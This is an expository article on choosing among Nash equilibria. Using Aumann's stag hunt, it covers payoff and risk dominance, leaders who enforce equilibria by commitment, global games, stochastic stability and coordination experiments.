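# Choosing among Nash equilibria by efficiency and leadership: when a leader can enforce the equilibrium it prefers

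## Games with several equilibria, and what it means to enforce one

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing only their own. Many games have several Nash equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, because nobody gains by switching sides alone. It hardly matters which of these two comes about. In other games, one equilibrium is better for every player than another, and the players can still get stuck in the worse one. Some theorists rank the equilibria by efficiency and ask whether players will reach the best one. Others ask what a single party can do about the problem by moving first, controlling part of a network, or promising payments.

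### Strategies, best replies and equilibria

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) describes a finite game by its players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A pure strategy is a definite course of action. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, such as a coin toss between two roads. Players evaluate lotteries by their expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. They choose independently, without binding agreements.

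A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. The equilibrium is strict if every player would do worse by changing strategy alone, so that each has exactly one best reply. Strict equilibria are always in pure strategies, because a player is willing to randomize between two actions only if both give the same payoff, and could then do equally well by choosing either one.

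Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; the first wins if the sides match and the second if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. His proof uses an adjustment that raises the probability of each pure strategy that would do better than the player's current mixture and scales the rest down. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of mixed strategies unchanged. That set is an equilibrium, because if any player had a better pure strategy, the adjustment would reduce the probability of the least profitable strategy in that player's mixture. The proof does not show how many equilibria a game has or which one people will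 play.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters must each decide, without seeing the other, whether to hunt a stag or hares. Catching the stag takes both of them, but either can catch hares alone, and does slightly better at it when the other is away waiting for a stag. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call the hunters Artemis and Calliope. They take the payoffs from an example by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which his paper *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) made famous. In each cell Artemis's payoff comes first.

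| | Calliope: Stag | Calliope: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches alone drops from 9 to 8. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches alone drops from 7 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore strict Nash equilibria. The two mismatched outcomes are not equilibria, since each hunter would rather have done what the other did.

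The game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Suppose Calliope hunts stag with probability p. Artemis then expects 9p from Stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from Hare. These are equal when p = 7(1 − p), which gives p = 7/8. The game is symmetric, so if each hunter chooses Stag with probability 7/8, neither can gain by changing. Each expects 7.875, and about 22 per cent of the time they choose differently and the one who chose Stag gets nothing.

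The figure of 7/8 is also how likely a hunter must think it is that the other will hunt stag before Stag is worth choosing. A hunter who puts that chance at 80 per cent expects 7.2 from Stag and 7.8 from Hare, so Hare is the better choice. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, contrasts this game, in which the rational choice depends on what a player believes about the other, with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does.

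(Stag, Stag) is the best outcome by any ordinary measure. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome gives some player more and no player less, and (Stag, Stag) is the only Pareto-efficient outcome in the table. A second measure is the sum of all players' numbers. When the numbers are losses, such as minutes in traffic, this sum is called the social cost, and lower is better. When they are payoffs, higher is better, and the totals are 18 for two stag hunters, 14 for two hare hunters and 8 for a mismatch. The sum can rank any two outcomes, but the Pareto comparison cannot always do so. For example, moving from (Hare, Hare) to (Stag, Hare) makes Calliope better off and Artemis worse off, so neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other, although the total falls from 14 to 8.

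None of this is part of the definition of a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two hare hunters meet that condition, and so do two stag hunters. Nash saw the difficulty and called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that a player can swap in a strategy from another equilibrium and the result is still an equilibrium. Two-player games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, always have this property. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, Nash's 1950 note, adds that all equilibria of such a game give a player the same expected payoff. The stag hunt has neither property. Its two equilibria give different payoffs, and if Artemis plays her strategy from the good one while Calliope plays hers from the bad one, Artemis goes hungry and would do better to switch.

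Refining the concept does not help much either. Game theorists have proposed many stricter versions of Nash equilibrium to rule out implausible cases, but van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, points out that a strict equilibrium survives all the standard ones, so (Hare, Hare) survives too. He also sees multiplicity as a threat to one of the main arguments for Nash equilibrium. According to that argument, if a theory of rational play recommends one strategy to each player, and everyone knows the theory, the recommendation must be a Nash equilibrium, or someone would depart from it. This assumes that the theory makes a single recommendation, but games often have several equilibria. Van Damme reports a result by Gul and colleagues that a generic game (one without exact coincidences among its payoffs) with k pure equilibria has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in all. The stag hunt, for example,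 has a third equilibrium besides its two pure ones. Choosing among equilibria therefore requires a further criterion, such as payoff dominance, which favours (Stag, Stag) because it gives every player more than any other equilibrium, or risk dominance, which favours (Hare, Hare) because hare is the safer choice for a hunter unsure of the other.

### One hunter moves first

Now suppose Artemis sets off first, and Calliope sees which way she has gone before choosing her own way. Artemis is the leader, the player who fixes a strategy first, and Calliope is the follower, who chooses after seeing it. Artemis's move is a commitment, meaning that she cannot change it once Calliope has seen it.

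We can solve such a game by starting with the last move. If Artemis has gone for the stag, Calliope gets 9 from Stag and 8 from Hare, so she hunts the stag too. If Artemis has gone for hares, Calliope gets 0 from Stag and 7 from Hare, so she hunts hares as well. Artemis can work this out before she leaves, so she is choosing between payoffs of 9 and 7, and she goes for the stag. Her best commitment together with Calliope's best replies is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

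Artemis can't do better by letting Calliope watch her set up a wheel that will choose her move at random. Let q be the probability that the wheel picks Stag. If q is above 7/8, Calliope's only best reply is Stag, and Artemis's expected payoff is 9q + 8(1 − q), or 8 + q. This is highest, at 9, when q = 1, which is the same as committing to Stag without a wheel. If q is below 7/8, Calliope chooses Hare and Artemis expects at most 7.

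Leadership solves the problem because Calliope, who needed to be at least seven-eighths sure of Artemis, can now see what she does. This works only if Calliope responds to what she sees. Suppose she vows to hunt hares whatever Artemis does. If Artemis takes the vow seriously, she hunts hares too, and neither gains by changing plans alone, so the bad outcome is still a Nash equilibrium of the game with ordered moves. But the vow is empty, because once Artemis is in the woods, Calliope would lose a point by keeping it. The German economist Reinhard Selten dealt with such cases in 1965 with subgame perfection, which requires the players' plans to form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the plans never reach. Working backwards applies this requirement and rules out Calliope's vow.

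Moving first does not let a leader escape every bad equilibrium, because the follower will only do what the follower wants to do once the leader has moved. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two partners choose high or low effort. Both get 7 if both choose high and 6 if both choose low. If they choose differently, the one who chooses low gets 8 and the other gets 5. If the leader commits to high effort, the follower chooses low and the leader gets 5. The leader therefore chooses low too, and both get 6, as they would without a leader.

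The leader's preferred equilibrium need not be everyone's favourite. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. At the opera, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. At the prize fight, these payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, both get 0. Going to the opera together and going to the fight together are both strict equilibria, and both are Pareto-efficient with the same total payoff, so efficiency gives no reason to choose one over the other. A player who can commit first can enforce the one they prefer, because the other then gets 1 by going along and 0 otherwise.

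### Proposing, inducing and enforcing

People speak loosely of "getting" others to play an equilibrium, and three different things hide in the phrase.

A player proposes an equilibrium by suggesting a strategy for each player that nobody wants to abandon if they expect the others to follow the suggestion. For example, if Artemis suggests that both players hunt stag, and each expects the other to do so, neither has a reason to do anything else.

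A leader induces an equilibrium by making a commitment to which the others' part in that equilibrium is a best reply, though not necessarily the only one. Suppose Artemis commits to the wheel with a 7/8 chance of Stag, which is her part in the mixed equilibrium. Calliope's part is then a best reply, but so is every other strategy she has, since Stag and Hare both give her 7.875.

A leader enforces an equilibrium when it commits to a strategy that makes the other players' part in the equilibrium their only best reply. For example, if Calliope sees Artemis commit to hunting the stag, Calliope does worse by doing anything but joining her. In a two-player game, a leader can enforce any strict equilibrium in the same way.

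Inducing and enforcing can give the leader very different payoffs. With the wheel at exactly 7/8, Calliope is indifferent, and Artemis expects 8.875 if Calliope chooses Stag and 0.875 if she chooses Hare. The higher figure follows from the optimistic rule, under which an indifferent follower picks the reply best for the leader, and the lower from the pessimistic rule, under which the follower picks the worst. Moving the wheel slightly, to 0.88, removes the difference here because Stag becomes Calliope's only best reply, and Artemis expects 8.88.

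Proposing an equilibrium is weaker still, because it does not change the game. (Hare, Hare) is still an equilibrium if Calliope ignores whatever Artemis tells her. Aumann's sharper objection is that Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever Artemis herself intends to do. If Calliope hunts stag rather than hares, Artemis's payoff rises from 0 to 9 if Artemis hunts stag and from 7 to 8 if she hunts hares. Artemis would promise to hunt stag in either case, so Calliope learns nothing from the promise. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing, because a speaker who expects to be believed has reason to keep her word, but not self-signaling, because she would like Calliope to believe it even when it is false. Farrell and Rabin found the argument forceful but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to bring about the stag hunt.

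Experiments with games of this structure have had mixed results. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), both players announced their intentions, and when both had announced the better equilibrium, fewer than half of the choices followed it. In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), only one player sent a message, and receivers answered an announcement of the efficient action with that same action 297 times out of 315. A proposal may well work, but it depends on the listener trusting the speaker, whereas an observed commitment does not.

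### Where the ideas come from

The oldest model here is one of two competing producers, published by the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838. Each chooses how much to produce, and the market price falls as the total rises. If the price is 12 minus the total and production costs nothing, then producing 4 units each is an equilibrium, in which the price is 4 and each earns 16. Stackelberg's *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934) let one firm go first. The follower's best reply to an output L is (12 − L)/2, so a leader who anticipates this reply produces 6 and the follower produces 3. The price falls to 3, the leader earns 18, and the follower earns 9.

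This leader gains by leaving the equilibrium of the original game, but once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would rather cut back to 4.5 units and earn 20.25. The plan therefore works only if the commitment is binding. Artemis, by contrast, has no wish to go back for hares once Calliope is beside her in the woods. A leader who steers towards an equilibrium of the original game has no reason to regret the commitment once the follower has complied.

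Nash's papers of 1950 and 1951 generalised Cournot's kind of equilibrium to all finite games. The study of commitment as a tactic owes most to Thomas Schelling and his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled the idea that the power to constrain an adversary may rest on "the power to bind oneself". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2005), in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, illustrates this with a general who burns the bridges behind his troops and so convinces the enemy that his troops will not retreat.

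Schelling also studied how people coordinate when nobody can commit or even speak. Asked to pick the same positive integer as a stranger, most of his subjects chose 1. Both players choosing any given number is an equilibrium, but 1 stands out, and such focal points let people coordinate without anyone proposing an equilibrium.

He warned that a commitment that is easy to reverse will win little from the other side. He also warned that if both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, they may end up with an outcome neither wanted, as when one partner buys a non-refundable ticket to the opera and the other buys one to the fight.

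## Ranking equilibria by efficiency, and whether players pick the best one

People who play games like this for money in a laboratory often end up in the worse equilibrium, although it seems natural to expect rational hunters to choose (Stag, Stag), which Artemis and Calliope both prefer. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten argued in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) that rational players would choose the equilibrium they both prefer, but Harsanyi later changed his mind.

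### Measures of efficiency

Harsanyi and Selten ranked equilibria by payoff dominance. In the stag hunt, (Stag, Stag) is payoff dominant because it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant only if the players agree that it is the best one. Suppose two people are planning an evening out. If they go to the opera together, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If they go to the prize fight together, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. Both get 0 if they split up. Each prefers a different equilibrium, so neither is payoff-dominant. We can still rank the two by total payoff, which is 6 for the opera and 3 for the fight.

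That ranking depends on the units. Payoffs represent a player's preferences, and multiplying them all by ten doesn't change what the player would choose. But multiplying the second person's payoffs by ten makes the opera total 5 + 10 = 15 and the fight total 1 + 20 = 21, which reverses the ranking. Totals can therefore be compared only when the players' payoffs share a unit, such as minutes or money. A payoff-dominant equilibrium has the higher total whatever the units, because every player gets more.

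Computer scientists and economists measure how much a group loses in equilibrium by comparing total costs or payoffs. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost of any outcome. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. Both are at least 1, and the price of stability is exactly 1 when some equilibrium is as good as the best outcome. For payoffs, the ratio is the highest possible total divided by the equilibrium's total.

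In the stag hunt, the highest possible total is 18. The three equilibria have totals of 18, 15.75 and 14, so the price of stability is 18/18 = 1 and the price of anarchy is 18/14, or about 1.29. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two partners, the best total is 14 and the only equilibrium has a total of 12, so both prices are about 1.17. Someone who can only steer players from one equilibrium to another can therefore prevent any loss in the stag hunt but can't reduce the loss in the prisoner's dilemma. Upper bounds on the price of stability have been proven for some classes of games, such as those in which people share the cost of building a network.

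Both prices need a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. If we add 100 to every payoff in the stag hunt, the hunters face the same choice as before, but the price of anarchy falls to 218/214, or about 1.02. The price also depends on which equilibria we count. In the original version of the evening out, where the payoffs were 2 and 1, both pure equilibria have a total of 3 and the price of anarchy is 1. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the two players often miss each other and each has an expected payoff of 2/3. Including it raises the price of anarchy to 2.25.

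### The argument for the payoff-dominant equilibrium

Schelling's simplest coordination game, which the economist Michael Bacharach named Hi-Lo, shows the problem without the stag hunt's risk. Two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, report that virtually everyone in experiments chooses High, but argue that standard game theory gives no reason to do so. High is the better choice only for a player who expects the other to choose it, and the other player is in the same position.

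Defenders of payoff dominance have tried to break this circle in several ways. One is to point out that the best equilibrium is conspicuous, as the number 1 was for Schelling's subjects. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that being conspicuous does not make an option worth choosing, because each player still needs a reason to think the other will act on what is conspicuous. People's tendency to choose conspicuous options may explain why they manage to coordinate, but it does not show that a perfectly rational player should choose them.

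Another way is to supply the missing expectation. A player who knows nothing about the other's choice might treat High and Low as equally likely. High then gives her 1 on average and Low gives 1/2, so she chooses High. Gold and Colman reject this argument because the other player can reason too. If the argument were sound, he would follow it and choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption that he is equally likely to choose either. In the stag hunt, the same assumption doesn't even favor the efficient equilibrium, since a hunter who gives the other an even chance of hunting stag expects 4.5 from Stag and 7.5 from Hare.

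A third argument is that the players would agree on the best equilibrium if they could talk, so they can work out the same agreement in silence. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993, *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*) say this nearly amounts to assuming collective rationality, and they offer a bet to test the intuition. If you accept, you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. The best equilibrium is for both of you to accept, but Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger. Aumann's objection to promises in the stag hunt also counts against this argument.

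Talk between players can also undermine an efficient equilibrium. Van Damme describes a three-player game in which the first player can either end the game immediately, giving everyone 1, or let the other two each choose between two plans. If both choose the first plan, all three players get 2. If both choose the second, they get 3 each and the first player gets nothing. If they choose differently, everyone gets nothing. Letting the other two choose, followed by the first plan, is an equilibrium that all three prefer to ending the game. But once the other two have the choice, they do better by agreeing to switch to the second plan. If the first player foresees this, they end the game and everyone gets 1.

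The remaining option is to say that rational players think as a group, and Gold and Colman defend a version of this called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What do we want?" and then does her part in whatever combination is best for the group. Team reasoners therefore choose High in Hi-Lo and Stag in the stag hunt. Team reasoning is different from caring about the other player, which would not change Hi-Lo. Both players always get the same payoff in that game, so any weighted average of the two payoffs gives the same table, with the same two equilibria.

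Team reasoning works when both players know that both reason this way. Bacharach extended it to players who are unsure. Suppose each hunter is a team reasoner with some probability and otherwise hunts hares. A team that wants the highest expected total should tell its members to hunt stag only if that probability is above 3/4. The threshold for an individual hunter was 7/8, so team reasoning lowers the threshold but doesn't eliminate it. It is also still unclear why a rational person should identify with the group. Gold and Colman think any attempt to prove that rationality requires it faces problems that probably can't be overcome, and they look to morality for a reason instead.

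### Risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten's other criterion, risk dominance, compares what each player would lose by switching alone from each equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses is risk-dominant.

A hunter who switches alone loses 1 at (Stag, Stag) and 7 at (Hare, Hare). The products of the two hunters' losses are 1 × 1 = 1 and 7 × 7 = 49, so (Hare, Hare) is risk-dominant.

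Van Damme gives two equivalent definitions of risk dominance that show why Hare is safer. The first adds up the confidence each player needs in the other to choose an equilibrium strategy, and the equilibrium is risk-dominant if the total is less than 1. Each hunter must be 7/8 sure of the other to choose Stag, so the total is 7/4 for Stag and 1/4 for Hare. The second compares areas in a square whose sides are the probabilities that Artemis and Calliope hunt stag. Stag is the best reply for both hunters in only 1/64 of the square, and Hare is the best reply for both in 49/64.

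The product of losses may look arbitrary, but Harsanyi and Selten derived it from four requirements for games with two players, two strategies and two strict equilibria:

1. Either one equilibrium dominates the other, or they tie.
2. They tie if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria.
3. The verdict depends only on the players' best replies.
4. Raising a player's payoff at an equilibrium never counts against that equilibrium, and it breaks a tie in its favour.

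Two such games have the same best replies exactly when their thresholds match, so the choice between equilibria can depend only on the thresholds. In symmetric games where the players prefer different equilibria, the thresholds add up to 1, so a sum of 1 must mean a tie. Raising a payoff at an equilibrium lowers a threshold, which favors that equilibrium.

Payoff dominance does not meet the requirement about best replies. Suppose each hunter loses 3 whenever the other hunts stag. The loss is the same whatever the hunter does, so nobody's best reply changes, and the products are still 1 and 49. But (Stag, Stag) now gives each hunter 6 and (Hare, Hare) gives 7, so (Hare, Hare) is now payoff-dominant. The products depend only on how much a player gains by choosing the best reply, while payoff dominance also depends on gains and losses that the player cannot affect.

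Harsanyi and Selten wanted a general theory that would recommend a single equilibrium in every game from its mathematical structure alone. Their theory ranks equilibria by payoff dominance first and uses risk dominance only when payoff dominance cannot decide, so it selects (Stag, Stag) in the stag hunt. They argued that risk matters only when players are uncertain of each other, and that a single best equilibrium removes this uncertainty.

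They knew of Aumann's objection and conceded in their postscript that free communication might not bring players to the best equilibrium. They wrote that anyone who thinks payoff dominance is part of rationality has to build it into the definition of rationality. Harsanyi (1995) gave up this ordering in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*. His theory measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, uses this to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to occur, and selects the most likely one as the solution. Gold and Colman report that Aumann's argument had persuaded him.

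### Small doubts about the payoffs

Two lines of research derive risk dominance without assuming it. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, start from the observation that players rarely know the payoffs exactly. In a global game, nature draws the payoffs from a wide range, and each player sees them with a small error.

We can see how this works by letting the value of hares vary. A hunter gets x from hares if both hunt them, and x + 1 if the other is waiting for a stag. If both wait for a stag, each gets 9, and a hunter who waits alone gets 0. Aumann's game has x = 7. If x is above 8, Hare is better whatever the other does, and if x is below 0, Stag is. Between 0 and 8, both hunting hares and both hunting stag are equilibria. Each hunter walks through the woods beforehand and forms an estimate of x that is slightly off.

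A hunter whose estimate is well above 8 hunts hares. If a hunter's estimate is exactly 8, the other's is as likely to be above 8 as below it, so there is at least an even chance that the other will hunt hares. Stag is then worth at most 4.5 and Hare at least 8, so this hunter hunts hares too. A hunter with an estimate slightly below 8 can therefore expect the same of the other, and should also hunt hares. This reasoning repeats for lower estimates until an even chance no longer favours Hare, which happens when 4.5 = x + 1/2, or x = 4. So hunters with estimates above 4 hunt hares, and the same reasoning, starting from estimates below 0 and moving up, shows that those with estimates below 4 hunt stag. The two products of losses are also equal at x = 4, so the hunters always play the risk-dominant equilibrium of the game they think they are in.

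In Aumann's game, both hunters can be nearly certain that x is about 7 and that the stag would be better for both of them, and still hunt hares. Artemis worries that Calliope worries that Artemis has seen a forest full of hares, and so on. The value of x never becomes common knowledge, however small the errors are, since that would require each hunter to know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

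The argument requires the range of possible payoffs to include some for which Stag is the obvious choice and some for which Hare is, because the reasoning starts from those cases. The two estimates must also concern the same uncertain quantity. Van Damme and Carlsson's stag hunt paper gives an example in which they don't. Suppose that a successful stag hunt is worth 1 to each hunter, that it needs everyone, and that staying out is normally worth 0.9. Each hunter also has a small, independent probability of coming across a hare too good to pass up. If that probability is 5 per cent, the hunt can still be an equilibrium for three hunters, because the other two will both turn up with probability 0.9025, which is above 0.9. With four hunters, the other three will all turn up with probability only 0.857, so the hunt can't be an equilibrium. But for any fixed number of hunters, both hunting and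 staying out are equilibria when the probability of finding such a hare is close enough to zero, so small doubts of this kind don't select between them.

With more than two players, the theories also stop giving the same answer. Suppose each hunter gets 1 if everyone hunts the stag, those who hunt it get nothing otherwise, and a hare is worth a fixed amount between 0 and 1. Each theory gives a limit on the hare's value, above which hunters should give up on the stag. The economist Werner Güth proposed that each player should treat all the others as a single opponent, which gives the same limit for any number of hunters.

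| Hunters | Güth | Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | van Damme and Carlsson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

With ten hunters and hares worth 0.15, the global games approach selects hares, while Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance selects the stag. Each method selects the stag only if hares are worth less than a certain limit. Both limits fall as the group grows, which at least fits the intuition that large groups find it harder to cooperate.

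### Mistakes over the long run

The other route to risk dominance doesn't require clever players. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, study a population whose members gradually switch to whichever strategy is currently doing better, except that occasionally someone switches at random. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studies players drawn at random from a large population. Each chooses a best reply to a sample of others' past choices, but occasionally makes a mistake.

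Suppose about 80 hunters meet in random pairs and each chooses the best reply to what the population did last time. If everyone hunts stag, about 10 have to switch by mistake at the same time before hare becomes the better choice for the rest. If everyone hunts hares, it takes about 70 simultaneous mistakes to move the population to stag. With a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, 10 particular hunters all err at once with probability 10⁻²⁰, and 70 do so with probability 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The population will sometimes be in each state, but it leaves the stag state far more easily, so the share of time it spends hunting hares approaches 100 per cent as mistakes become rarer. Young calls an equilibrium stochastically stable if the share of time spent in it does not approach zero as mistakes become rarer. In games with two players and two strategies, this is essentially the risk-dominant equilibrium, but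 in larger games the two can differ.

*Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), a paper that extends the theory to groups who change strategy together, cites Glenn Ellison's finding that the wait for enough mistakes to move a population to another equilibrium can be extremely long. A population that starts out hunting stag could keep doing so for longer than humans have hunted. Ellison also found that the wait shortens when the population can move between equilibria in small steps.

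The result also depends on how people make mistakes and how they learn. The models above assume that mistakes are equally rare in every state. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved that if error rates may vary with the state, a suitable choice of rates can select any stable state. This is a serious weakness because nobody has a good independent measure of how often people err under each convention. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in 1996 that a population that copies successful players, rather than choosing best replies, may settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

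### What people do without a leader

Clark and colleagues, whose subjects' broken promises came up earlier, also had pairs play without a chance to talk. The experiment's 160 subjects played ten rounds, with a different partner each time. Some played a game with the same structure as Artemis and Calliope's, and others played a version in which hunting hares gives the same payoff whatever the other hunter does. Without talk, most subjects settled on the risk-dominant action, and both partners chose the efficient action in 5.5 per cent of pairings in the first game and 2 per cent in the second. With talk, these figures rose to 18.5 and 70 per cent. Aumann would expect the larger rise in the second game, because a hunter who gets the same payoff from hares either way has no reason to lie about going after the stag.

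The best-known experiment on larger groups is reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). In groups of 14 to 16, each subject chose an effort level from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds. The payoff in dollars was 0.60, plus 0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 0.10 times the subject's own effort. Subjects could not talk, and after each round they learned only the lowest effort.

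Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. If all choose 7, each earns $1.30, and if all choose 1, each earns $0.70. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 1.30/0.70, or about 1.86. Someone who chooses 7 earns only $0.10 if anyone else chooses 1.

In the first round, 31 per cent of the 107 subjects chose an effort of 7 and two chose 1. By the tenth round, 72 per cent chose 1, and the lowest effort in every group was 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

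The payoffs may explain why group size matters so much. Raising your effort by one level costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everyone else goes at least that high, so it is worth doing only if you think they are more likely than not to do so. With one partner, you need to be 50 per cent sure of that person, but with 14 others acting independently, you need to be about 95 per cent sure of each one. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, compares the problem to a faculty meeting that can't start until everyone has arrived, where everyone would like to start on time but nobody wants to wait for the last person.

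Van Huyck and colleagues later ran a version in which payoffs in groups of nine depended on the median effort instead of the lowest, so one careless person couldn't drag the group down. In Crawford's account, subjects begin uncertain about each other and learn to predict each other over time. When payoffs depend on the lowest effort, early uncertainty tends to make the lowest of many choices low, and people adjust towards it. By the time they can predict each other, the group is stuck in a poor equilibrium. If he is right, theories that look only at the payoffs miss part of the explanation, because the result depends on how people started and what they saw. Those theories did predict where the large groups would end up. In a simplified game with two effort levels and the same ratio of cost to benefit, both risk dominance and global games predict low effort in any group of three or more and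 make no prediction for pairs.

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicts individual choices well. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* describes a game in which the same equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and only half of the subjects chose it. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* combines data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. Subjects hunted stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but this was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to do so. They also hunted stag more often when it remained the best choice under greater doubt about the other player, and this predicted their choices better than whether stag was risk-dominant.

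Large groups can do better when their members choose whom to play with. In experiments that allowed this, hard workers refused to play with people who made little effort, and those they excluded soon learned to work harder. Groups then reached the efficient equilibrium whatever their size, and their total earnings were 40 to 60 per cent higher than those of groups that could not choose.

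## One leader and one follower

Many of the hunters who went after hares in the experiments may have done so only because they doubted that the other hunter would go after the stag. A leader can remove that doubt, but how much this helps depends on whether the follower has one best reply or several.

### Enforcing a strict equilibrium

A leader can enforce an equilibrium by committing to its part if and only if the other part is the follower's only best reply. Once the follower has seen the commitment, any other reply gives it a lower payoff, whatever the two players believed about each other beforehand. If the follower has another equally good reply, it may choose that one, so the commitment no longer determines the outcome. Every strict equilibrium meets the condition, so a leader can find the strict equilibria in the payoff table and commit to its part in the one that gives it the highest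 payoff.

This argument doesn't depend on the leader's payoffs, because the leader can't change its strategy once it has committed. If the follower has only one best reply, the leader can enforce an equilibrium even when it is indifferent between two of its own strategies, which means the equilibrium is not strict. This can't happen in a generic game, where the two players' equilibrium strategies always mix over the same number of pure strategies. If the follower has only one best reply, the leader must also be playing a pure strategy, and the equilibrium is strict. A leader in a generic game also can't enforce a mixed equilibrium exactly, because the follower mixes too and so has more than one best reply.

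If the equilibrium is strict, the leader's commitment can also be imperfect. In Aumann's stag hunt, Calliope still hunts stag if there is up to a one-in-eight chance that Artemis will hunt hares instead. The more the follower would lose by choosing something else, the less precise the commitment has to be.

The equilibrium the leader prefers may not be the efficient one. Here the leader chooses the row, the follower chooses the column, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

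| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Both (T, l) and (B, r) are strict equilibria. The leader commits to T and gets 3, and the follower gets 1, for a total of 4. Committing to B would have given a total of 8. The leader can't do better by mixing. If it plays T with probability p, the follower chooses l when p is above 6/7, which gives the leader 3p, and r when p is below 6/7, which gives the leader 2(1 − p). Neither payoff exceeds 3.

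So the leader gains 1 and the follower loses 5. If we change the follower's 6 to 600, the leader still commits to T, and the total payoff is 4 instead of 602. There is no general limit on how much a leader's choice among equilibria can reduce the total payoff, because the leader ignores the size of the follower's payoff.

The problem goes away when one strict equilibrium is payoff-dominant. Both players then rank it first among the strict equilibria, so a leader choosing among these will enforce it, whichever player leads. In the stag hunt, it also gives the leader 9, the highest payoff in the table. In other games, a leader may prefer an outcome that is not an equilibrium, and may be able to get it.

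### When the follower has several best replies

If a commitment leaves the follower with several best replies, the follower's payoffs alone don't determine which one it will choose. Theorists then assume that the follower breaks ties either in the leader's favor (the optimistic rule) or against the leader (the pessimistic rule). The leader's value under the optimistic rule is the highest payoff it can reach. Under the pessimistic rule, it is the highest payoff the leader can guarantee, or come as close as it likes to guaranteeing.

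These two games, by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, show when the choice of rule matters. They differ only in the follower's payoffs in row B.

| | Game 1: l | Game 1: r | Game 2: l | Game 2: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9, 9 | 0, 9 | 9, 9 | 0, 9 |
| **B** | 5, 7 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 7 |

In both games the leader would like to play T and have the follower reply l, which gives each player 9. But a follower who sees T gets 9 from either column, and the leader gets nothing if the follower chooses r.

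In Game 1 the leader can deal with this by playing B with a small probability. If that probability is 0.01, the follower gets 8.98 from l and 8.97 from r, so l is its only best reply, and the leader expects 8.96. As the probability shrinks toward zero, the leader's expected payoff approaches 9. Both rules therefore give a value of 9, although under the pessimistic rule no commitment reaches it.

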